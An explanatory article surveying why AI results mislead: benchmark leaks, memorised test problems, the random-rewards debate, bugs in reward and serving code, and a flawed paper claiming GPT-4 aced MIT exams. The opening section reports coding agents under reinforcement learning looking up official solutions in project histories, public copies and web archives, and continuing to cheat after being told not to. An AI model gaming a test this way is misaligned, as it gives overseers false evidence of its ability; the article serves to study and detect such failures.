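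The cause was easy to find. The benchmark's builders had put each software project back to its state before the fix, but they had left the later changes, including the official solution, in the project's record of changes. Poolside was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and the model had learned to look the solution up. After the staff removed the record, they found agents (models that can use tools and take many steps on their own) searching for solutions in public copies of the projects, and then in web archives and software stores. Explicitly telling the agents not to cheat reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

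This is outcome (b), a real score with a different cause from the one claimed, because new tasks built the same way would also have contained their solutions. A score that depends on memorised questions drops when the model is given new ones, so it belongs under (a).

The most direct way to catch a model looking up answers is to read its *transcripts*, the logs of what it wrote and did. This is slow, so Adams and colleagues also use language models as judges. The judges did well on known kinds of cheating, but they are built to find those kinds and can miss new ones. People also disagree about whether some cases count as cheating. During one graphics task, for example, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it, as many human programmers would.

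Transcripts can also contain signs that a model has memorised a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules from hidden tests while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. In a separate check, the researchers had the model list its instructions for a task about harmonising a tune in the style of Bach. It listed the four vocal ranges used in the hidden test, although the instructions gave no ranges. This could be ordinary knowledge, since textbooks give conventional ranges for choral singers. The increase from one task to nine is harder to dismiss, though an automatic judge counted the cases. A model can also use a memorised answer without mentioning it in the transcript.

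Rerunning a test with the answers out of reach gives an estimate of how much they had raised a model's score. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes one way to do this, which is to hide the project's record and block the main code-hosting site. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, compared scores under standard and stricter conditions. On SWE-Bench Pro, its Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1, but the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Stricter conditions may also block some honest research, so cheating may not explain all of the larger losses. Still, the Opus 4.6 result is a good reason not to assume that a model used a leak just because one existed.

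### A disputed discovery

A claimed scientific discovery is harder to check than a benchmark score, because there is no list of test questions to search for. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude model had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, looking for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's gene-editing tools, but nobody yet knew what the new system does. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

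Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen objected that he and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes for four years. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding". His group had not published the work, but it had used Claude for years and given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. Mestre also told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that his group had analysed the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents used as evidence, and had shared that analysis with Claude.

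Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Mestre does not allege that the company took it deliberately. He raised the possibility that his material had reached the training data, but he thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic's account suggests. The company's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from and did not publish their exact prompts.

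The two groups may also have made the same discovery independently, since both were searching for the same kind of enzyme and used some of the same public data. In 2023, ReNegade Therapeutics, a company Mestre had advised, filed a patent application that covered the enzymes. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, so Claude could also have learned about the enzymes from public text, though perhaps not about the repeats beside them, which Mestre's group says it noticed later.

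Both sides accept that the enzymes and the repeats exist, but they disagree about how independently Claude found them. Anthropic could do much to settle this by publishing the prompts and the agents' logs, and by repeating the search with a version of Claude whose training data ended before Mestre's group noticed the repeats. If that version also found the system, Mestre's conversations could not be the reason. If it failed, that might only mean that an older model is worse at searching.

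## Why did random rewards make a mathematics model better?

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a mathematics model improved greatly when they rewarded its answers at random. Researchers have argued about the reason since then, and contamination is also a suspected cause here.

They used *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a term introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024). The model writes several answers to a problem, in this case 16, and a program compares each final result with the known solution. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training algorithm, called GRPO, then works out each answer's *advantage*:

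A = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO makes tokens (words or parts of words) more probable if they are in an answer with a positive advantage, and less probable if the advantage is negative.

### The coin-flip result

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba had built for mathematics, with five different rewards. Their main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model got 49.4% of them right before this training.

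| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 earlier tries | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box format | 13.8 |

A reward decided by a coin flip doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If most of the rewarded answers were right, so were most of the penalised ones, so the effects of rewards and penalties should cancel on average. Yet the model improved, and it also improved when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. When the chance was zero, the model didn't change, as expected.

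The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama models (from Meta) and OLMo models (from the Allen Institute for AI) mostly gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse.

### Clipping and a habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Even so, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. The share of answers with code rose to 95.6% during training with random rewards.

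If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. A more direct test was to make the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score by 15.0 points, but the same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

But why would a coin flip strengthen a habit? Shao and colleagues suspected *clipping*, a step that stops GRPO from changing the model too much at once. GRPO updates the model several times on the same batch of answers. For each token, it tries to increase

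min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and ε was 0.2. With random rewards, this has three effects:

1. While ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, upward and downward pushes are equally likely and cancel out.
2. Above 1.2, a positive advantage no longer has any effect but a negative one still does, so the average push is downward.
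3. Below 0.8, only a positive advantage has an effect, so the average push is upward.

A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach the upper limit only at 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the token never gets the downward push. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

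Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a problem that didn't involve language. When they applied GRPO to a choice between two options with the same average reward, it drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start. A simpler algorithm without clipping didn't show this drift.

The evidence from the mathematics model is less clear. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. However, two of their three methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could have prevented the gain. The third method, deleting the clipping step from the code, gave erratic results, and some runs reached high scores. Even with clipping, Oertell and colleagues saw GRPO raise the model's performance with one random seed and lower it with another.

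Code cannot be the only habit involved either. Shao and colleagues repeated the training that rewarded wrong answers, but gave no reward to any answer containing the word "python". The model improved as much on MATH-500 as before, but less on harder tests.

### Remembered test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that training had helped the model recall memorised answers. They had models complete each MATH-500 problem from its first 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, it completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500, but it doesn't show that the gain from random rewards came from memory.

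Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, each with 5 or 10 steps, and trained the model on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards produced small, unstable gains at most. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

However, the new problems were also long calculations with fractions and powers, while MATH-500 problems mostly require some mathematical insight. Wu and colleagues also had to change the correct reward to give partial credit for close answers, because the model almost never got all the decimals right. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long calculations.

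The American AIME competition allows a closer comparison, because its exams are similar from year to year. Random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points on the 2024 exam, which included problems the model could complete from memory. On the 2025 exam, written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the memory explanation, but each exam has only 30 problems, so the difference is a few problems at most.

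Wu and colleagues agree with Shao and colleagues that clipping favours whatever the model is already likely to produce. They think this was memorised answers, while Shao and colleagues think it was a useful way of working.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (January 2026) looked for the memorised answers inside the network. They first measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. As Qwen was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama, both rose. Qwen got better at producing the answers but worse at modelling the questions, as one would expect if it had learned to jump to stored answers.

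Next, Yan and colleagues copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and checked whether the original then answered correctly. Copying worked well up to layer 20 and much less well from layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of an answer and that later layers adapt to it. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons there, they could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated tests.

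These experiments show that the neurons affect the score, but not that they store memorised answers. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Questions that the model solved because it had switched to code would also count as leaked.

Their choice of tests raises another doubt. They studied MinervaMath as a contaminated test because it was one of the two on which the score changed most. But Wu and colleagues had found that the model could complete only one of MinervaMath's 272 problems (0.37%) when given the first 60% of each. Unless the model had seen reworded versions, a large gain on a test it barely remembers is evidence that memory isn't the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues also found a small gain on LiveMathBench, which they attributed mainly to better formatting. The model improved on the same questions there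 whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

### Gains in other models

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts. They derived an upper limit on how much clipping can change an update and concluded that the effect is too small to teach a model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping mainly makes the model's answers less varied. This doesn't necessarily raise the score, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer.

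Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. If these results hold, contamination in Qwen's mathematics models cannot explain everything. The Llama result is the stronger evidence, because QwQ comes from the same team as Qwen and may share some of its training data. But the Llama result conflicts with what Shao and colleagues found for Llama, and Chen and colleagues also relied mainly on MATH-500.

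Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, sum up this third account as "model strength". A strong model makes few mistakes, so a coin flip rarely rewards a wrong answer. That may explain why random rewards do a strong model little harm, but it is harder to see why they would help. The argument about clipping is not decisive either, because a tiny bias in each update could add up over hundreds of updates.

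### Where the score started

All of these explanations assume that there was a large gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned this after examining seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argued that most of the papers had understated how well the models did before training, because of poor prompts, unsuitable settings or programs that failed to recognise answers. In several papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested properly.

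In other evaluations, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 64% on MATH-500 before any extra training, not 49.4%. Against that baseline, random rewards added about 7 points and correct rewards about 14. But these gains compare scores from two different test set-ups, and the trained models might also have scored higher with the better set-up used in the other evaluations. A fair comparison would use the same set-up before and after training.

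There is good evidence that the model's starting score depended heavily on how it was prompted. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without the standard chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking. They concluded that much of the apparent gain from training came from the model adapting to the template.

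Repetition is another likely cause. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), about 20% of the model's answers to MATH-500 ended in repeated text, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model. A model that keeps repeating itself may never state its result, so any training that happens to stop the repetition will raise the score. Llama's lower rate of repetition might also help explain why it gained so little.

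In the same paper, a second language model also graded the answers, counting right ones even without the requested box, and the scores hardly changed. This suggests that the gain did not come only from a fault in the scoring program. The trained model gave more right answers, though it may have been able to reach them before the training.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The effect of random rewards also depends on what the model practises on. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-Math received random rewards on WildChat, a broad collection of chatbot prompts, it improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC, another competition test. This result fits both main explanations, since practising on general conversation should bring out neither mathematical habits nor memorised solutions.

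A better experiment would create the suspected causes on purpose. OLMo 3 is a good model to start from because its training data are public and, according to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), its scores do not rise under random rewards. Researchers could further train four copies: one on the MATH-500 problems with their solutions, one on other problems solved in Python style, one on both, and one on ordinary mathematical text. They would train each copy with random rewards, with and without clipping, using the same number of updates and several seeds. Before and after this random-reward training, they would test each copy on MATH-500 and on new problems of the same kind, each time using the best prompt they could find.

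If memory explains the gain, only the copies that saw MATH-500 should improve, and only on MATH-500. If the coding habit explains it, the copies that learned to write Python should also improve on the new problems, provided the habit helps OLMo as it helps Qwen. It would support Chen and colleagues if the gain remained without clipping, and Chandak and colleagues if it disappeared under the best prompt. Repeating the experiment with larger and smaller models would test whether the gain depends on the model's strength.

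The answer also affects how to classify the case. If the gain came from memorised problems, the case is outcome (a), because the gain would disappear on new problems. If training strengthened a useful habit, it is outcome (c), a real improvement with an ordinary cause. A mixture seems most likely, because a prompt alone can produce most of the gain and the model has clearly memorised much of the test.

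Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism behind the gains to future work in their first version, but in their revised summary of February 2026 they name clipping as the cause and say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Gupta and Joshi, whose October 2026 review covers 58 studies, still call the question open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. But they think the studies agree that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful.

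They recommend that anyone proposing a new reward also try a random one, use more than one family of models, and test on problems written after the model's training cutoff. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

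## Which strange behaviours came from faults in training or serving code?

Researchers have argued about random rewards for more than a year. Other strange behaviours were easier to explain because developers could read the system's code, rewards and logs. They found faults in the code that computes rewards, the choice of what to reward, the simulated environment where a model trains, and the software that delivers a trained model's answers. Most of these cases are outcome (c), real behaviour with an ordinary cause.

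### A flipped sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. People read four continuations of a passage and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned from their choices to give any continuation a score, r. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 to get high scores.

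The score alone is a poor guide, because GPT-2 can find nonsense that the reward model happens to rate highly. In a similar task with no other restraint, it wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to the continuation, ρ is the probability the original model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a continuation 1,000 times more probable, the logarithm is 6.9, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.69. Scores typically vary by about 1.

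While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the whole reward, R, would reward the model for unhappy text and for straying from normal language, which would normally produce gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for straying. The paper doesn't include the faulty code, but the result makes sense if the penalty changed sign twice and so still worked as a penalty.

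| What the code computes | What training favours | Expected text |
|---|---|---|
| r − β × log(π / ρ) | High scores, close to the original model | Fluent and cheerful |
| −r + β × log(π / ρ) | Low scores, far from the original model | Gibberish |
| −r − β × log(π / ρ) | Low scores, close to the original model | Fluent and as bad as possible |

The instructions had told the human raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, so such text had the lowest scores. GPT-2 soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the passage.

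Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the best possible model under this reward, in which each continuation's probability is proportional to ρ × e^(r/β). Suppose that two continuations are equally likely under the original model, that their scores are +1 and −1, and that β is 0.5. The correctly trained model is then e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to produce the better one as the worse one. With the sign of r flipped, it is about 55 times as likely to produce the worse one. The output was fluent because ρ is still a factor in both cases, so text that the original model would almost never write stays rare.

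The researchers slept through the training run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that any rater should be able to halt training, as workers in a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord. So the raters were probably reading the explicit text while the researchers slept, and had no way to stop the training.

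The bug produced text that looked deliberate, whereas people tend to expect bugs to produce garbage. An outsider who saw only the finished model might well have concluded that somebody had trained it on pornography or sabotaged it.

### Rewards that taught an unwanted habit

A reward can also teach the wrong thing when the code is correct. In the same project, GPT-2 learned to summarise news articles and Reddit posts from human choices. The best-trained version copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Raters preferred its news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. They also suspected that raters in a hurry chose copied sentences because those are quick to check.

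ChatGPT began to use the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked the investigators to count them too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It gave no absolute figures, so the words may still have been rare.

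Mentions of goblins became more common with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. If the cause had been a general fashion for goblins on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

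The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which explains some of the goblins. To see whether training had added more, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and checked how each reward had scored them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, because it scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. A reward unaffected by the words should do so in about half. OpenAI did not report how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were.

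Goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, where this reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked mentions of them during training and found that they rose by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. OpenAI also described a feedback loop, in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for further training. It found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

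GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, which is good evidence that the model had learned the habit. The evidence that the Nerdy reward started the habit is a little weaker, because two rates that rise together may have a common cause, such as another reward that favours whimsical writing. Training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would settle this, but OpenAI reported no such experiment.

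OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. The company therefore instructed Codex, its coding tool, to "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant, wording that Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* recounts that people noticed the instruction before they had an explanation for it. OpenAI published one on 29 April, about five months after its first count.

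A reward for playful writing happened to favour certain words, such as "goblin". OpenAI applied the reward under one set of instructions, but it also changed how the model wrote under others. This spread was a real effect of learning, even though the original cause was ordinary. A habit of flattering users could spread in the same way, and it would be much harder to find than an overused word, which can be counted.

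### The full moon and other features of the game

A model can also behave strangely because its environment has changed. In 2024, the researchers Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk were working with an agent that plays the dungeon game NetHack. The agent usually scored about 5,000 points, but one day it scored only about 3,000. As Ars Technica reported that June, they suspected their own code and software, but going back to earlier versions did not help. The agent's developer then suggested that the cause was probably a full moon, because NetHack checks the computer's clock and plays slightly differently when the moon is full.

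The moon was full when the agent did worse, and this affects play in NetHack. Set Side B's *The CRPG Addict Reaches Nethack 3.1* explains that the game uses the computer's clock to work out the phase of the moon and raises the player's basic luck by 1 when the moon is full. Better luck should help a player, so it is odd that the agent did worse. It may have learned from games played at other times of the month and coped badly with the difference, but the date alone is not enough to tell which change caused the problem.

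The game divides the lunar month into eight phases, so its full moon lasts nearly four days. If the researchers had reinstalled some software on the last of those days, the score would have recovered and they would probably have blamed the software. A better test is to set the clock to another date and change nothing else.

In the NetHack case a rule of the game lowered the score, but more often a learning program finds a fault in its simulated world that raises it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand stories about evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs, keep the ones that score best, copy them with random changes, and repeat.

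In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated their movements in small time steps, using a simple method that was accurate enough for ordinary motion. With very fast motion the errors added up, and some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which pushed them through the water at impossible speeds.

Years later, Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots. Their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest parts sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed them back out each time, and these pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor.

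In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and began to suspect the simulator. The simulator stored the force on the aircraft as a number of limited size, and values that were too large rolled over to zero. The controllers were applying enormous forces, which it sometimes recorded as zero. This is outcome (b), because the controllers did get those scores but could not have landed an aircraft safely.

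Commercial games can have such faults too. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a program to play the Atari game Q*bert, and it triggered a decades-old bug that the game's original developers had not known about. After the program finished the first level in a particular way, the platforms blinked and the points kept coming. The best score by a program rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

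These stories don't show how often a surprising result from an evolutionary algorithm is a bug, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes and published 32 of the 90 submissions they received. Some of the surprising results in their collection were valid. Babak Hodjat's system, for example, solved a logic problem with fewer rules than seemed possible. The researchers suspected a fault in the scoring and tested the solution on every possible case, expecting it to fail. It passed them all, because it used the order in which the computer applied the rules.

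### Faults between the model and its users

The software that runs a trained model can make its answers worse even when the model has not changed. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had deteriorated. At first the company could not tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, but they persisted and became more frequent, and it opened an investigation in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults that overlapped in time. It also states that Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand or server load, evidently in reply to a common suspicion.

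| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers | From 4 September |
| A wrong setting made very unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A fast method for choosing tokens sometimes lost the best one | 25–26 August | Worse answers, on some requests and not others | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

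Anthropic published the share of requests affected only for the first of these faults. That fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

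A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect many users. If each request has a 1% chance of going wrong, someone who sends 36 requests has a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.99³⁶). The bad answers were actually less evenly spread than this, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other.

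The token-selection fault can produce wrong text even when the model's calculation is right. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The serving software discards the least likely tokens and picks at random among the rest, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" 90%, "a" 5%, "located" 3% and "Lyon" 2%. If the software mistakenly drops "Paris", the chance of picking "a" rises to 50%, "located" to 30% and "Lyon" to 20%. The user may then read that the capital is Lyon.

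Anthropic had seen a version of this in December 2024, when its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to always select that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model's probabilities were in a 16-bit format, but the program that translates code for Google's TPU chips had moved some steps to a more precise 32-bit format. In the 16-bit format, for example, 0.4012 becomes 0.4004. If one step takes 0.4012 as the highest probability and another step, using rounded values, looks for a token with at least that probability, it can miss the most probable token.

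In August 2025 the engineers rewrote this code to remove the rounding problem, and took out the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. The software saved time by using an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method should have made mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but for certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests it returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change there. It also withdrew the change on Sonnet 4, although it never managed to reproduce the bug on that model. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

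Complaints about Claude Code returned in the spring of 2026. According to Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*, users speculated that the company was trying to save money. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) again gives three causes, all of them in the software around the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* supplies the dates:

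- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released code that was meant to delete old reasoning once, after a conversation had been idle for an hour. A bug made the program delete it again at every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had done things. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Wider tests then showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

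The users' suspicion had some basis, although they were wrong to think that the model itself had become worse. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the reasoning setting, accepting slightly worse answers in return for speed. The reason it gave was waiting time, not cost.

### Why these faults stay hidden

Most software stops or gives an obvious error when a programmer makes a serious mistake, but neural network training "fails silently", as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019). In his example, a programmer gets more training data by adding a mirror image of every picture, which is a common trick. If the label depends on left and right, the programmer must swap it too. If the programmer forgets, half of the pictures will have wrong labels, yet the network may still work quite well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored pictures, for instance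 by their backward lettering, and reverse its answer for them. The *Recipe* adds that a badly configured network will usually still train, but work a bit worse. Nobody will notice unless they know how well it should have worked.

In June 2018, OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, had begun beating amateur human teams at the video game Dota 2 (OpenAI, 2018). The winning version had trained with several bugs, including one that gave a large penalty for reaching level 25. In *jsevillamol's shortform*, jsevillamol quotes OpenAI's remark that it is possible to beat good humans "while still hiding serious bugs", and takes the case as a hint that small errors in a reward may do less damage than people often assume. That is a fair reading, but level 25 was then the highest in the game and many matches end before a player reaches it, so the penalty may seldom have mattered.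 By contrast, the flipped sign in GPT-2's reward affected every piece of text and ruined the model overnight. jsevillamol suggests distorting a reward on purpose to see how much error the training can tolerate.

Learning can work around a fault in a simulator. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks to control a simulated robot arm, and found that a new experiment took five times as long as earlier ones. They watched the arm and saw it swing its elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, so that the whole robot turned. A change to the simulator had disabled the main motor. The arm still reached its targets, so the fault showed only in the slow training and odd movement, and a test of the final result would not have revealed it.

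A finished model can also compensate for faults. Anthropic's tests did not detect the worse answers that users had reported in August 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Even if Claude had never recovered, the first fault would have been hard to find with an ordinary benchmark. If it spoiled 0.8% of answers, a model that normally gets 80% of 500 questions right would score about 0.6 points lower, while the standard error of such a score is 1.8 points. The fault was much easier to notice for users whose conversations kept returning to the wrong servers, because they got one poor answer after another.

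## Which remarkable scores and failures came from faults in the test?

Anthropic's ordinary tests missed the faults in its servers. In other cases, the test itself is faulty because some questions have no answer, the answer key is wrong, or the scoring code has a bug. These faults can make a model look much better or worse than it is.

### A perfect score at MIT

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 had answered every question in a test drawn from degree courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They had collected 4,550 questions from 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. For the test they picked 288 at random, leaving out questions that used images or lacked a recorded solution. They then went through five steps:

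1. GPT-4 answered every question without any examples. GPT-4 also did the grading, by comparing each answer with the official solution and giving it a mark from 0 to 5. On this first try, it solved 90% of the questions.
2. For questions without full marks, the researchers added the three most similar questions in their collection to the prompt, with solutions. The total rose to 93%.
3. For what was left, they also asked for step-by-step reasoning (95%).
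4. They then had GPT-4 criticise and revise its answers (97%).
5. Finally, they told it to answer as various experts would (100%).

Each method was tried only on questions that the earlier ones had not solved, so the score could never fall. The official solutions were also used to decide when to stop trying. On a multiple-choice question with four options, someone who knew nothing could get full marks this way by the fourth try. A lenient grader inflates the score further. If GPT-4, as the grader, passes one wrong answer in five, a question that the model always gets wrong still has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries (1 − 0.8⁵).

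Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, became suspicious within an hour of starting to read the paper. Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT 4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023) summarises what they found. Ten questions were unsolvable, so a perfect score was a warning sign. If all ten were in the test, no method could legitimately have scored above 96.5%. Some of the worked examples in the prompts also gave away the solution, probably because exam problems often have several parts with the same introduction, and a search for the most similar question tends to find another part of the same problem.

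The students also reran the first step and, with volunteers, began grading the answers by hand. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct and 32% were wrong. The rest were graded mostly correct or came from invalid questions. Chowdhuri and colleagues warned that they had not yet double-checked these grades. But even if all the rest were counted as correct, the total would be 68%, far below 90%. The first step involved no examples and no retries, so most of that gap probably came from GPT-4's grading.

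On 24 June, three professors who co-wrote the paper said that a colleague had posted it without the consent of many co-authors and despite known problems. They added, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The perfect score was outcome (a), although a model that could answer more than half of these questions was still impressive in 2023.

### Faults in scoring code

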